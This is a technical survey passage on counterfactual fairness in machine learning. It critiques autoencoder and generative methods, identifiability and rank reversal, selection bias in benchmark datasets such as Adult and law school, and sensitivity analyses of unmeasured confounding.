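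Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, follow the three steps of a counterfactual. The encoder does the abduction, the analyst switches A, and the decoder makes the prediction. For the driver whose car has redness 2.5, well-trained networks would return a counterfactual redness of 0.5, as the equations did.

Methods differ mainly in how they measure D. Pfohl and colleagues proposed mCEVAE in 2019 for predicting clinical risk. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of U across groups. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2023) introduced ADVAE, which instead trains a second network to predict A from U and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. The second network can detect subtler differences between the groups,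 but its failure proves only that this particular network found none.

Neither penalty can prevent a reversal of ranks. Every term of the objective has the same value whether the networks learn X = 2A + U or the reversed model, X = 2A + (−1)^A U, so which one they learn depends on arbitrary factors such as their starting weights. Rotating several latent variables in one group would also leave the objective unchanged.

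### Leaving group information in, or taking too much out

Even if ranks stay the same, an autoencoder can fail in two opposite ways, which Kim and colleagues illustrate with earlier designs. CEVAE, which Louizos and colleagues built in 2017, does not let A affect the features X. The decoder has to rebuild X from U alone, so any effect of A on X ends up in U. In the red car example, U would have to include the two points of redness that come from group membership. Switching A would then leave the car's redness at 2.5, so the race-blind price 1.5X would look perfectly fair even though it contains a penalty of 3.

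The network mCEVAE lets A affect X, and its penalty makes the distribution of U similar in every group. The penalty removes from U what A caused, but also anything merely correlated with A. For example, the region where a person's grandparents lived is a fair input and may help predict who repays a loan. The penalty still pushes it out of U, so when the decoder rebuilds the person with another race, it tends to fill in a region typical of the other group.

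Kim and colleagues show this with photographs of celebrities, in which they change whether the person has a moustache. Having a moustache is correlated with sex but does not cause it, so the person's sex should stay the same in the counterfactual photograph. A separate classifier recognised the same sex before and after the change in 85% of mCEVAE's images, compared with 94% for their own network, DCEVAE.

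DCEVAE splits U into two parts. The first is used to generate the descendants of A and has to be independent of A. The second is used to generate the remaining features and may be correlated with A. To enforce the independence, an extra network compares people's latent variables with a version in which the first part is shuffled among people. If the network cannot distinguish the two versions, the first part carries no information about A.

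The method therefore assumes that an analyst can sort the features into descendants of A and others, and that the two parts of U are independent of each other. Kim and colleagues used US census data, with sex as the protected attribute and high income as the outcome. They treated race, age and native country as unaffected by sex, and all other features as descendants of it. In the data, the effect of sex on the probability of a high income was 0.194. DCEVAE estimated 0.183, mCEVAE 0.148 and CEVAE 0.095. CEVAE's low estimate is consistent with U absorbing part of the effect of A.

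These figures don't test counterfactuals for individuals. Kim and colleagues also report what they call counterfactual effects, but these are averages among people of the same race and native country, neither of which is affected by sex. Without confounding, such averages are identifiable, so the researchers could take the correct answers from the census records. A network that reversed everyone's rank would have scored just as well.

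In their proposition on identification, Kim and colleagues prove that recovering the joint distribution of the latent and observed variables is enough to recover the counterfactual effect. They do not prove the difficult part, that an autoencoder can recover this distribution, and the two red car models show that the data do not determine that distribution.

The proof also calculates the wrong quantity. It sets A to 1 and then infers U from the features x, as if the person had shown those features with A = 1. A driver with A = 0 and a car of redness 2.5 has U = 2.5, so their accident rate is 7.5 in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. The proof's formula describes drivers who would have a redness of 2.5 after an intervention sets A to 1, and these drivers have U = 0.5 and an accident rate of 1.5. DCEVAE itself avoids this error because its encoder uses the person's actual A.

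### Learning without a given causal graph

Ma, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, tried to do without sorting the features as well. They concede that counterfactual fairness is "in principle impossible" without any causal model, and make two general assumptions instead. The first is that no other variable causes the protected attribute. The second is that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group, while its correlation with other variables may vary.

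Their system, CLAIRE, starts with an autoencoder that has one of the two kinds of penalty. For each person, it draws 20 values of the latent variables, decodes them with each possible value of A, and averages the results into one counterfactual record per group. It then trains another network to summarise records and predict the outcome from the summary. This network has to give similar summaries to a person's actual and counterfactual records. A further penalty favours summaries for which the same predictor works best in every group, to exclude variables whose link to the outcome is spurious.

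The assumptions do not identify the counterfactual, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues do not prove that they do. Suppose education affects salary in the same way in both groups, as they require. The equation for salary is then the same whether people would keep their rank in education or swap places if their group changed.

CLAIRE was more useful as protection against errors in the graph. In a simulation with a known causal model, Ma, Zhang and colleagues gave Kusner and colleagues' 2017 method a graph with some arrows reversed. The unfairness of that method's predictions, measured as the Wasserstein distance between predictions in different counterfactual worlds, rose from 3.07 to 3.79. CLAIRE, which uses no graph, scored 2.58 with an opponent network and 2.63 with the maximum mean discrepancy.

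The 3.07 is surprising, since the 2017 method should be fair when it has the right model. This may be partly because the noise in the simulation has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 2 in another, so the features give a more precise estimate of U in some groups than in others.

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, present a newer method for unknown graphs that does not infer latent variables. They object that autoencoder methods rely on strong structural assumptions. Their method starts from a graph that an algorithm has learned from data, in which the direction of some arrows remains unknown. They state that the counterfactual prediction is unidentifiable if the evidence about a person includes a descendant of A, and they calculate lower and upper bounds on it. They then penalise a predictor for the worst violation of counterfactual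 fairness within those bounds.

The limits seem to reflect only uncertainty about which variables are descendants of A. If the graph is fully known, only one set of descendants is possible, so the lower and upper limits are the same number. But Plecko and Bareinboim proved that even a complete graph does not determine that number.

### Auxiliary variables

In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that nothing causes the protected attribute A. For instance, one can partly deduce the distribution of race from where people live. Their system, EXOC, adds a latent variable S′ that causes both A and the outcome, and a control variable S″ that depends on the outcome. A penalty with weight γ pulls S′ and S″ together. A larger γ is meant to make predictions fairer, but with some loss of accuracy.

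On simulated law students, raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the typical prediction error from 0.875 to 0.909 and reduced the Wasserstein distance between counterfactual predictions from 3.9 to 2.8.

The theory behind EXOC is weaker than these results suggest. EXOC's causal graph replaces the arrow from A to the outcome with arrows from S′ to both A and the outcome, so it assumes that A has no direct effect on the outcome. The graph is wrong if universities or employers react to race.

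Tian and colleagues also derive two limits on how much the outcome can change when A changes from a to a′, for a linear model with normal variables. With K for knowledge, σ for standard deviations and α and β for the strength of the effects, the limits are

$$\delta_{\text{old}} = |\alpha(a'-a)| + 3\sqrt{2}\,|\beta|\,\sigma_K, \qquad \delta_{\text{EXOC}} = 3\sqrt{2\big(\tilde\alpha^2\tilde\sigma_{S'}^2 + \tilde\beta^2\tilde\sigma_K^2\big)}.$$

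The EXOC paper concludes that EXOC's limit is tighter than that of the older model, which predicts from knowledge alone. This is true only for some parameter values. If a′ − a and all the effects and standard deviations equal 1, the older model's limit is 5.2 and EXOC's is 6. In both formulas, the student's counterfactual version also has a newly drawn value of knowledge, K, whereas counterfactual fairness compares two versions of a student with the same knowledge. The paper has no identification theorem.

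### Generating the counterfactual directly

In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactual features directly from a person's actual features, without using a latent variable. They first described their method, the generative counterfactual fairness network (GCFN), in a 2023 preprint of the same title, where they classed mCEVAE, DCEVAE and ADVAE as unidentifiable and GCFN as identifiable.

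Let M be the features that A affects and X the features it does not. A generator network G takes X, A and M and outputs a value of M for each group. The analyst replaces the output for the person's actual group with the real M. A second network, the discriminator D, sees the resulting pair and guesses which value is real. Training solves

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(X,\tilde G)_A\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big\|M - G(X,A,M)_A\big\|^2 .$$

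G̃ is the pair that the discriminator receives, and D(X, G̃)_A is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The squared term trains the generator to reproduce the real M for the person's own group. If the generator succeeds, the values it generates for a group have the same distribution as the real ones.

The predictor h comes next. Its loss is the ordinary prediction error plus λ times the unfairness penalty

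$$\max_{j=1,\dots,10}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(X,M) - h(X,\hat M^{(j)}_{A'})\big)^2\Big],$$

where the second argument is the counterfactual M from generator j. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues train ten generators and penalise the predictor according to whichever makes it look least fair.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The main lemma in the preprint relies on these conditions:

- Once we account for X, no hidden factor links A with M.
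- People with any given X occur in both groups.
- M is a single number that depends on A, X and one noise term, and it always rises or always falls, smoothly, as the noise term increases.
- The generator is a smooth function of M.

Under these conditions, a person's counterfactual is one of two values:

$$m' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(m)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad m' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(1-F_a(m)\big),$$

where F_a is the distribution function of M in group a among people with the same X. Either people keep their rank or the ranking reverses. For the person in group 0 who scored 160 in the earlier test score example, the counterfactual score would be 168 or 144. The two values remain because the lemma allows M to rise with the noise term in one group and fall with it in the other. With the same direction in both groups, only 168 would be left.

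The researchers call the remaining ambiguity a measure-preserving indeterminacy, since a reversal leaves every distribution unchanged. A method is normally called consistent if it converges on the truth as the amount of data grows. The researchers redefine consistency so that converging on either candidate counts. Which candidate a generator finds depends on its starting weights and the training procedure.

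#### Whether the identification problem is gone

Leaving out the latent variable does not by itself help with identifiability. An encoder and decoder turn a score of 160 into a counterfactual score in two steps, and the generator does so in one, but both methods require information about how scores in the two groups are linked. The assumption about the noise term reduces the candidates to two. An autoencoder with one latent variable, independent of A, and a decoder that is monotone in each group would have the same two candidates. Identifiability depends on the analyst's assumptions, so it is misleading to treat it as an advantage of one network design over another.

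The 2026 version is more explicit about this than the preprint. It states that without such assumptions nobody can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, "even with infinite data", and is meant to prompt discussion of when the criterion is achievable.

Penalising the worst of ten generators is sensible when there are two candidate solutions, but the ten may not include both. If only 5% of training runs reach the reversed solution, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten generators will. With a single feature M, an analyst could avoid this risk by calculating both candidates from the formula. With several features, as the preprint notes, there is a continuum of solutions, and ten generators can't cover it.

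The worse of two candidates is also not the worst case overall. A predictor that uses only the size of a driver's deviation from the group mean, |X − 2A|, is fair whether people keep their ranks or reverse them, because reversal changes only the sign of the deviation. But if X₀ and X₁ have a correlation of 0.9, as in one row of Silva's example, the size of the deviation usually differs between the two worlds, and the predictor is unfair.

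This predictor would also be useless to the insurer. Accident rates in the example are 3U, and the insurer cannot tell from the size of U, without its sign, whether a driver has more or fewer accidents than average. Protecting against both candidates would therefore remove all the useful information about accidents.

#### A predictor that cannot use the protected attribute

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues do not let the predictor h use the protected attribute A, because they say it "could only make the predictive model unfairer". The red car example contradicts this, because the fair formula, 3X − 6A, must include A to remove the effect of group on colour.

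To apply their penalty to this example, we take redness X as the only feature, squared error as the prediction loss, bX plus a constant as the predictor, and a generator that keeps ranks. A change of group moves redness by 2, so the penalty is (2b)² = 4b². The average squared error is 2b² − 6b, up to a constant. With λ = 0.5, the value in their main experiments, the total is 4b² − 6b, which is smallest at b = 0.75.

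| Predictor | Change in prediction when group changes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind regression | 3 | 4.5 |
| Penalised predictor without A | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 3X − 6A | 0 | 0 |

The penalty halves the unfairness and makes the predictions worse. Larger values of λ would push b towards zero, where the prediction does not depend on colour. A nonlinear network could be fair without being constant, but it would have to give the same prediction for any two cars whose redness differs by 2.

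A second lemma in the preprint limits the true unfairness of h to a multiple of the generator's error plus the penalty. The constants in the inequality are too small, because the square of a sum can exceed the sum of the squares. Even with larger constants, the predictor is fair if the generator's counterfactuals are correct and the penalty is zero.

#### Results on simulated data

In the preprint, the researchers compared GCFN with mCEVAE, DCEVAE, ADVAE and other methods on data for which they knew the true counterfactuals. One dataset had 10,000 artificial people. For two others, they took the residence and race of real law students, treated sex as the protected attribute, and simulated the remaining variables for 101,570 cases. They scored each method by its accuracy minus a multiple of its unfairness, and varied the multiple from 0.1 to 1. GCFN scored highest, by up to about 30%, and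 its lead tended to grow as the multiple increased.

Another test measured how far the generated features were from the true counterfactual ones. The average squared error was 0.14 for the artificial people and 0.05 and 0.08 for the two sets of law students, on a scale where copying the actual features would give an error of 1. So the generator did not simply copy the actual features.

The simulations hardly test the identification problem, because the noise terms have a variance of only 0.01. In the artificial dataset, the counterfactuals under kept and reversed ranks differ by twice the noise term, so their average squared difference is 0.04. If group membership shifts the feature by 1, the generator's own error is 0.14, well above that difference. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues note that the two counterfactuals nearly coincide when the feature varies little.

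The autoencoders therefore probably score lower because of how they fit the data, for instance by leaving group information in U, and not because they produce the wrong counterfactual among those that fit. The result still favours GCFN and supports the claim about consistent estimation, but it provides little evidence about identifiability. The lemma also covers only one feature affected by sex, whereas the simulated law students have two, grades and entrance scores.

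### What benchmarks can check

A simulation can show that a method fails even when its assumptions hold. Because the true counterfactuals are known in a simulation, researchers can check whether an encoder leaves group information in U, whether results vary between training runs, and how many records a network needs. They can also deliberately violate an assumption, as Tan, Chen and Du did by making the direction of monotonicity flip.

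A more demanding benchmark would use pairs of models that produce the same data but different counterfactuals, such as the original and reversed red car models. A method receives identical records from both models, so it can't systematically return the right counterfactuals for both. If it is exactly right about the first model, its average squared error on the second is 4, twice the variance of redness. Only a method that reports a range or uses outside information could do well on both.

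Real records don't contain counterfactuals, so any fairness score for individuals has to use ones generated by a model. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues therefore don't rank methods on real data. They report that on census records their penalty made the predictions for men and women more alike, which is evidence of demographic parity.

GCFN was slightly more accurate than COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending (67.5% compared with 66.4%). Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, GCFN labelled 35% as high risk, compared with 42% for COMPAS. This is an improvement in error rates, but it does not establish counterfactual fairness, because no defendant's record shows what the prediction would have been if the defendant's race had been different.

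Other researchers score methods on real data, and their results depend on where the counterfactuals come from. Ma, Zhang and colleagues judged predictors of law school grades using counterfactuals from the 2017 knowledge model, which they treated as the truth. Tian and colleagues used the same selection of 20,412 students but took the counterfactuals from an autoencoder with an independence penalty. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between predictions for different counterfactual versions of the students, so zero is ideal.

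| Predictor | Counterfactuals from the knowledge model | Counterfactuals from an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores and race | 65.7 | 82.7 |
| Both scores only | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge K | 0.019 | 3.98 |
| CLAIRE | 0.018 to 0.019 | 4.10 |
| EXOC | not tried | 3.88 |

The distances must be in rescaled units, since first-year averages in these data have a standard deviation below 1. The two studies roughly agree on the ordinary regressions, but for the predictors that are supposed to be fair, the second set of distances is about 200 times the first. CLAIRE does as well as K or slightly better in the first column, and worse in the second. K's near-zero distance is unsurprising, because the model used to evaluate this predictor also defines K.

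Both studies also compare only the overall distributions of predictions, so neither could detect a reversal of ranks.

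## How the selection of people into a dataset affects the latent variables

Most of the identification theorems assume that the latent variables U are independent of the protected attribute A, and networks such as DCEVAE have penalties to enforce this. But even if U is independent of A in a whole country, it may not be in a dataset, because most datasets contain only people who passed some filter, such as admission to law school or approval for a loan. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic made this argument in their 2022 paper on selection and ignorability. Fawkes's *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reprints the paper and adds an example.

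### Why independence amounts to a randomised trial

A structural equation computes X from A and U, so setting A to a gives everyone the value X_a = f(a, U). This differs between people only because their U differs. If U is independent of A, then X_a is too:

$$X_a \perp A \quad \text{for every } a.$$

This condition, called ignorability, implies that the people who really belong to group a show what everyone else would have looked like in group a. In a randomised trial, assigning the treatment by coin flip justifies this. The untreated patients would, on average, have fared like the treated ones if they had been treated.

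Fawkes and colleagues point out that most fairness data offer no comparable justification for assuming ignorability. In the law school records, ignorability for sex would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the entrance test and had the same distribution of scores as the women who did apply. The assumption would be less plausible for similar records from the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education. Most of the men at college then would probably not have been there if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades.

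The argument also assumes that A shares no cause with the other variables, which Fawkes and colleagues call ancestral closure. They report that almost every causal model they found in the literature on counterfactual fairness makes both assumptions, explicitly or implicitly.

### How a filter creates dependence

Suppose that a disability lowers a person's test score by one point, so that the score is X = U − A, where A is 1 for disabled people and 0 for everyone else. In the population, U follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of A. A dataset contains only the people who scored above 0.

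A person without the disability enters the dataset if U is above 0, and a disabled person enters if U is above 1. Half of the first group and 16% of the second meet these thresholds. Within the dataset, U averages 0.80 among non-disabled people and 1.53 among disabled people, so it depends on A.

An analyst who sees only the dataset can fit a model in which U is independent of A and people keep their rank. The median disabled person in the dataset scored 0.41 and the median non-disabled person scored 0.67, so the model gives 0.67 as the disabled person's counterfactual score. The true score is 1.41, which is higher than the scores of 84% of the non-disabled people in the dataset. The theorem on rank-preserving models identifies a unique but wrong counterfactual, because its assumption that U is independent of A is false in this dataset.

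The filter in this example uses only the score, but it still changes how A and U are related among the people selected, because the score depends on both. A filter that uses only A does not change the distribution of U among people with the same A. For example, if a survey randomly contacted twice as many women as men, the women in it would still resemble women in general.

Fawkes added a more extreme example in 2025. The protected attribute A and the latent variable U are independent coin flips, X is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and the dataset contains only people with X = 1. Everyone in the dataset then has U = 1 − A, so A completely determines U, although the two were independent before selection.

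### When a model of selected people can be right

Let S = 1 for the people in the dataset. Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the wider population, and then ask when it also holds among the selected. By their Proposition 2, a model with independent latent variables and ancestral closure can have the correct counterfactuals for the selected people if and only if

$$X_a \perp A \mid S = 1 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

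Proposition 3 restates this as a condition on the selection process. For every pair of groups a and a′ and every x that occurs in group a,

$$\frac{P(S = 1 \mid X = x, A = a)}{P(S = 1 \mid A = a)} \;=\; \frac{P(S_{a'} = 1 \mid X = x, A = a)}{P(S = 1 \mid A = a')}.$$

S_{a′} indicates whether a person would have been in the dataset as a member of group a′. The left side is the chance of selection for people with record x, relative to the average chance in their own group. The right side is the chance of selection for the same people if they had belonged to the other group, relative to the average chance in that group. The condition resembles counterfactual fairness applied to selection, except that one group may have a higher overall selection rate than the other.

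The disability example violates this condition. A disabled person who scored above 0 was certain to be selected, and still would have been without the disability. Dividing by the selection rates gives 1/0.16, or about 6.3, on the left and 1/0.5 = 2 on the right.

Fawkes and colleagues list three situations in which the condition could hold:

- The dataset covers the whole population, as a census does.
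- Selection is unrelated to A or to the potential outcomes, as in a random sample.
- Selection depends on both, but the effects cancel exactly.

The third situation would require a cancellation that violates faithfulness, and they see no obvious reason to expect one. Law school records don't fit the first two situations, since law students are neither the whole population nor a random sample of it.

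In Silva's example with normal distributions, ignorability held, so only the correlation r between scores in the two worlds was unknown. When ignorability fails, the analyst also doesn't know the overall distribution of scores that the selected members of one group would have had in the other.

The same kind of selection can leave ordinary prediction unharmed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) considers data in which selection depends on both X and A, and X predicts the outcome in the same way in every group. The best predictor based on X for the selected people is then also the best for the full population. Good predictions on new applicants are therefore no evidence that the latent variables are right.

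### Checking the Adult income data

Testing Proposition 3 directly would require knowing who would have been selected in another group. Fawkes and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that no probability exceeds 1. Replacing the counterfactual probability with 1 and rearranging gives their Corollary 5. If the condition holds, then for every x

$$P(S = 1 \mid X = x, A = a) \;\le\; \frac{P(S = 1 \mid A = a)}{P(S = 1 \mid A = a')} \;=\; \frac{P(A = a \mid S = 1)\,P(A = a')}{P(A = a' \mid S = 1)\,P(A = a)}.$$

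The last expression follows from Bayes' rule and depends only on the sex ratios in the dataset and the population. If an analyst can find one kind of woman whose chance of being in the dataset exceeds this threshold, no model with independent latent variables and ancestral closure has the correct counterfactuals.

| Dataset | Women in the dataset | Women in the population | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
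| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.753 |
| German Credit | 31% | 51.6% | 0.421 |

The Adult dataset contains records of 48,842 Americans from 1994, and is usually used to predict who earned more than $50,000. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed articles on algorithmic fairness and found 118 that used Adult, more than used any other dataset. Women make up 33% of the dataset but 50.9% of the population, so they were (0.33 × 0.491)/(0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475 times as likely as men to be included.

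The dataset's creators kept everyone in the census data who satisfied fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Every woman who met the rules was therefore included with probability 1, which is greater than 0.475, so the data violate the inequality. The same reasoning applies whenever a fixed rule decides who is included and one group meets it less often than another.

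#### The source was a survey, not a census

Fawkes and colleagues describe the dataset's source as the US census database. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. Most American women who met the inclusion rules were therefore not in the dataset, and an eligible woman's chance of inclusion was far below 0.475.

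We can repair the argument by treating the survey's respondents as the wider population. If the survey sampled households more or less at random, ignorability is about as plausible among its respondents as in the country as a whole. The sex ratio should also be similar, so the threshold hardly changes.

The probability of 1 is slightly too high. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset from the survey and got 49,531 people, 689 more than the original. They attribute the difference to a filter on survey weights that they could not reproduce. So about 99% of the people who met the other rules were included, which is still far above the threshold.

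This selection affects the test of DCEVAE, which used the Adult data. The effect of sex on income that Kim, Shin and colleagues treated as correct comes from comparing men and women who had already passed the filter. If sex affects who passes, this comparison does not give the true effect of sex on income, even on average.

Ding and colleagues built a replacement, ACSIncome, from a much larger survey. It includes only people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least $100, so it has the same problem if women meet these conditions less often than men. But an analyst could avoid the problem here by including people who did not work, since the survey has their records and the researchers' software lets users define new tasks.

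#### Law school and German Credit

For the other two datasets, Fawkes and colleagues give thresholds but do not show a violation. The law school threshold also seems to be wrong, since their main text gives 0.753 but the calculation in their appendix gives (0.438 × 0.503)/(0.562 × 0.497) = 0.789. To reject the independent models, one would have to find a combination of grades and test scores for which more than 75% or 79% of women, depending on which threshold is correct, are in the records. The records alone are not enough to establish this, because they contain nobody who stayed out of law school. One would also need, for example, figures from the organisation that runs the entrance test on how many women got each score.

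The German Credit data describe 1,000 bank customers who applied for a loan. The threshold here is 42%, so some kind of woman would need a greater chance than that of being among the 1,000. This is hard to imagine if the wider population is all of Germany, and somewhat easier if it is one bank's customers. The threshold is also doubtful because the figure of 31% women has no firm basis. Fabris and colleagues report that sex cannot be reliably retrieved from this dataset, although many fairness studies use it.

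#### Why passing proves little

A dataset can satisfy the inequality and still have badly distorted latent variables. In the disability example, the threshold for disabled people is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32, and the dataset violates the inequality because it includes everyone who scored above 0. If it instead included a random fifth of those people, each disabled person who scored above 0 would have a 20% chance of inclusion, and the dataset would satisfy the inequality. But random sampling does not change the distribution of U in either group, so the counterfactual score of 0.67 would be as wrong as before.

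Fawkes and colleagues say that passing the test is not good evidence for a model. An analyst who wants to assume independent latent variables has to argue that one of the three situations in which selection does no harm applies.

### Demographic parity among the selected

Proposition 6 extends the undisputed half of Rosenblatt and Witter's claim, that counterfactual fairness implies parity, to selected data. Any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a model with independent latent variables satisfies parity in the dataset, whether or not the model is correct. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that if selection has made the model wrong, the analyst has achieved only parity.

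Fawkes and colleagues prove in Corollary 7 that ignorability holds among the selected people if and only if all predictors that are counterfactually fair under the true model satisfy parity among them. To show that parity can otherwise fail, they construct a predictor that takes a person's record and draws at random from the correct distribution of what that person's features would have been in one fixed group. This predictor is counterfactually fair because it gives the same distribution of predictions whichever group the person belongs to. But its predictions differ between the groups in the dataset, because different kinds of people were selected from each group.

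The disability example shows both results. A predictor equal to the true U is counterfactually fair, but it violates parity because its average in the dataset is 1.53 for disabled people and 0.80 for the others. A predictor equal to a person's rank within their group satisfies parity but is not counterfactually fair. It gives the median disabled person 0.50, but would have given the same person 0.84 without the disability.

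A failed parity test on selected people therefore doesn't show that a predictor is counterfactually unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, which derives its test from the same implication, acknowledges in a footnote that its data may have been collected after selection but does not address the issue further. The tests on law students' estimated knowledge need the same caution, because admission may have made the students' real knowledge differ by sex.

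#### Other meanings for the counterfactuals

Fawkes and colleagues consider whether the counterfactuals from a model of selected people could have some other useful meaning. One option is to restrict them to people who would have been selected whichever group they belonged to. In the disability example, these are all the disabled people in the dataset and 32% of the others. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell from the records which 32%. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients die during a trial, because they cannot tell which patients would have survived under both treatments.

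Another option is to imagine that a person's sex changes at the moment of application. The person has their grades and test score by then, so a model should leave both unchanged. The counterfactual application is the same file with a different entry for sex, and calculating it requires no latent variables. This approach answers a narrower question, because it treats any effect that sex had on the grades as acceptable.

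### Why race is left out

Fawkes and colleagues apply their propositions to sex, not race. A baby's sex is close to random, so a country's population is roughly like a large trial in which sex was assigned at random. A baby's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, all of which affect later life, so ignorability for race is implausible even before any selection takes place.

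Adding the parents' race to the model as another protected attribute would not help much, because their race is correlated with the same circumstances one generation earlier. It is also unclear whether a counterfactual change of race should change those circumstances, since the answer depends on what race is.

Leaving race out does not make models of race any safer, because a model with ancestral closure and independent latent variables still implies ignorability for race. There is less reason to believe that ignorability holds for race than for sex.

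### Silva's replies

Silva calls the paper excellent and fully agrees that selection bias is extremely important. Silva even thinks that Fawkes and colleagues do not go far enough, because selection often changes between a model's training and its use, which harms predictions even when fairness is not a concern. Silva disagrees with them about what counterfactual fairness requires.

#### Ancestors of the protected attribute

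Fawkes and colleagues state that counterfactual fairness explicitly requires ancestral closure. Kusner and colleagues use this term to mean that any cause of a protected attribute must also be protected. If only a person's own race were protected, a predictor could discriminate on the basis of their mother's race.

Silva denies that this was ever a requirement. The 2017 paper says that a predictor may use a cause of A that is not itself protected. It adds that if this seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, since one would typically expect their causes to be protected too. Silva says the passage came out of a discussion with reviewers and takes responsibility for its confusing wording. Choosing what to protect is a value judgement that the analyst makes, and the definition does not determine it.

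Silva is right about the definition. Fawkes has since conceded that ancestral closure could be questioned, depending on whether one imagines changing a person's sex from birth or only within a hiring process. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* shows that the assumption is not essential in practice, because its causal diagram lets race and the outcome share an observed cause, such as birthplace.

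The argument about selection still holds. Fawkes and colleagues chose sex because it plausibly shares no cause with the other variables, so they can grant ancestral closure in the population and still show that selection breaks ignorability. Controlling for birthplace would not solve the problem, because a filter on test scores still makes U depend on A among people born in the same place.

Silva also considers it irrelevant that most published models assume ignorability, because the papers presenting them introduced new ideas and kept their examples simple. This is a fair defence of the 2017 paper but not of later studies that use the same models to score predictors on real records.

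#### The disabled applicant

Fawkes and colleagues describe a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who gets good enough grades to apply despite this is probably exceptional. But under ignorability, disabled applicants would on average have looked like ordinary applicants if they had been born without the disability. A predictor based on a model that assumes ignorability would therefore treat this person as an average applicant, which seems unfair.

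Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise the achievement. If the causal model is monotone, so that nobody would have scored lower without the disability, and the predictor rises with both of a person's potential scores, then a disabled applicant's prediction is at least as high as that of a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This is because the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without the disability, and the other applicant would have scored no higher with it.

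The reply is correct, but it establishes only the direction of the difference. In the disability example, the predictor could be the average of a person's two potential scores. If a disabled and a non-disabled applicant both scored 0.41, the disabled applicant's prediction is higher by 1 point under the true equation, but by only 0.22 under the rank-preserving model fitted to the selected people. That model is also monotone, so it satisfies Silva's condition even though it understates the difference.

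A model that ignores selection comes close to treating exceptional applicants as average, although the definition of counterfactual fairness does not. To avoid this error, an analyst needs data on people who were not selected or a credible model of how selection worked.

How much selection matters depends on how strict the filter is, which the propositions do not measure. With a cutoff of 0, the rank-preserving model recovers about 26% of the disability's effect on the median disabled person. A cutoff of −2 would exclude 16% of disabled people and 2% of the others, and the model would recover 83% of the effect. Both datasets fail the condition in Proposition 3, but the second might be good enough for many purposes.

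## Sensitivity analyses of estimation error and unmeasured confounding

An analyst may suspect that the latent variables depend on the protected attribute, or that a model has estimated them badly, but not know how large the dependence or error is. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a particular amount of either, calculates how unfair the predictor would be, and repeats the calculation for larger amounts. The approach goes back to Jerome Cornfield's work on how strong a hidden cause of both smoking and lung cancer would have to be to explain the association between them. The original conclusion stands if experts find the required strength implausible.

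### Correlated noise terms

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this approach to additive models. Their main example is the law school data, with race as A, prior grades as G and the entrance score as L:

$$G = g(A) + \epsilon_G, \qquad L = h(A, G) + \epsilon_L.$$

The functions g and h are polynomials. Model A, the analyst's guess, assumes that the two noise terms are independent. Model B has the same form but gives them a correlation p, as they might have if some hidden factor, such as parental support, affected both grades and scores. The procedure has four steps:

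1. Fit Model A, estimate each student's noise terms and train a predictor f on them.
2. Choose a value of p and fit Model B to the same records.
3. Use Model B to calculate the grades and score each student would have had with a different race.
4. Put these counterfactual values through Model A's equations to get new noise terms, and apply f again.

If Model A were correct, the predictions in steps 1 and 4 would be identical. The measure of counterfactual unfairness is the average squared difference between them:

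$$\mathrm{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\hat\epsilon_i) - f(\hat\epsilon_i')\big)^2.$$

With two noise terms, each fit is fast enough to try a grid of correlations. With more, the number of combinations grows exponentially, and some combinations are impossible. For example, if two variables are uncorrelated, a third cannot have a correlation above 1/√2 (about 0.71) with both. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore set a maximum size for every correlation and use gradient ascent to search for the combination that makes the predictor most unfair. They acknowledge that their formula does not guarantee a valid set of correlations.

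On the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from 0, rose gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that a small misspecification caused the jump and numerical instability caused the final climb. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both datasets, two ordinary regressions, one with race and one without, had higher unfairness scores at every level of confounding. Kilbertus and colleagues concluded that predictors built for counterfactual fairness degrade less than standard ones, even under strong confounding.

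### Why this kind of confounding should do no harm

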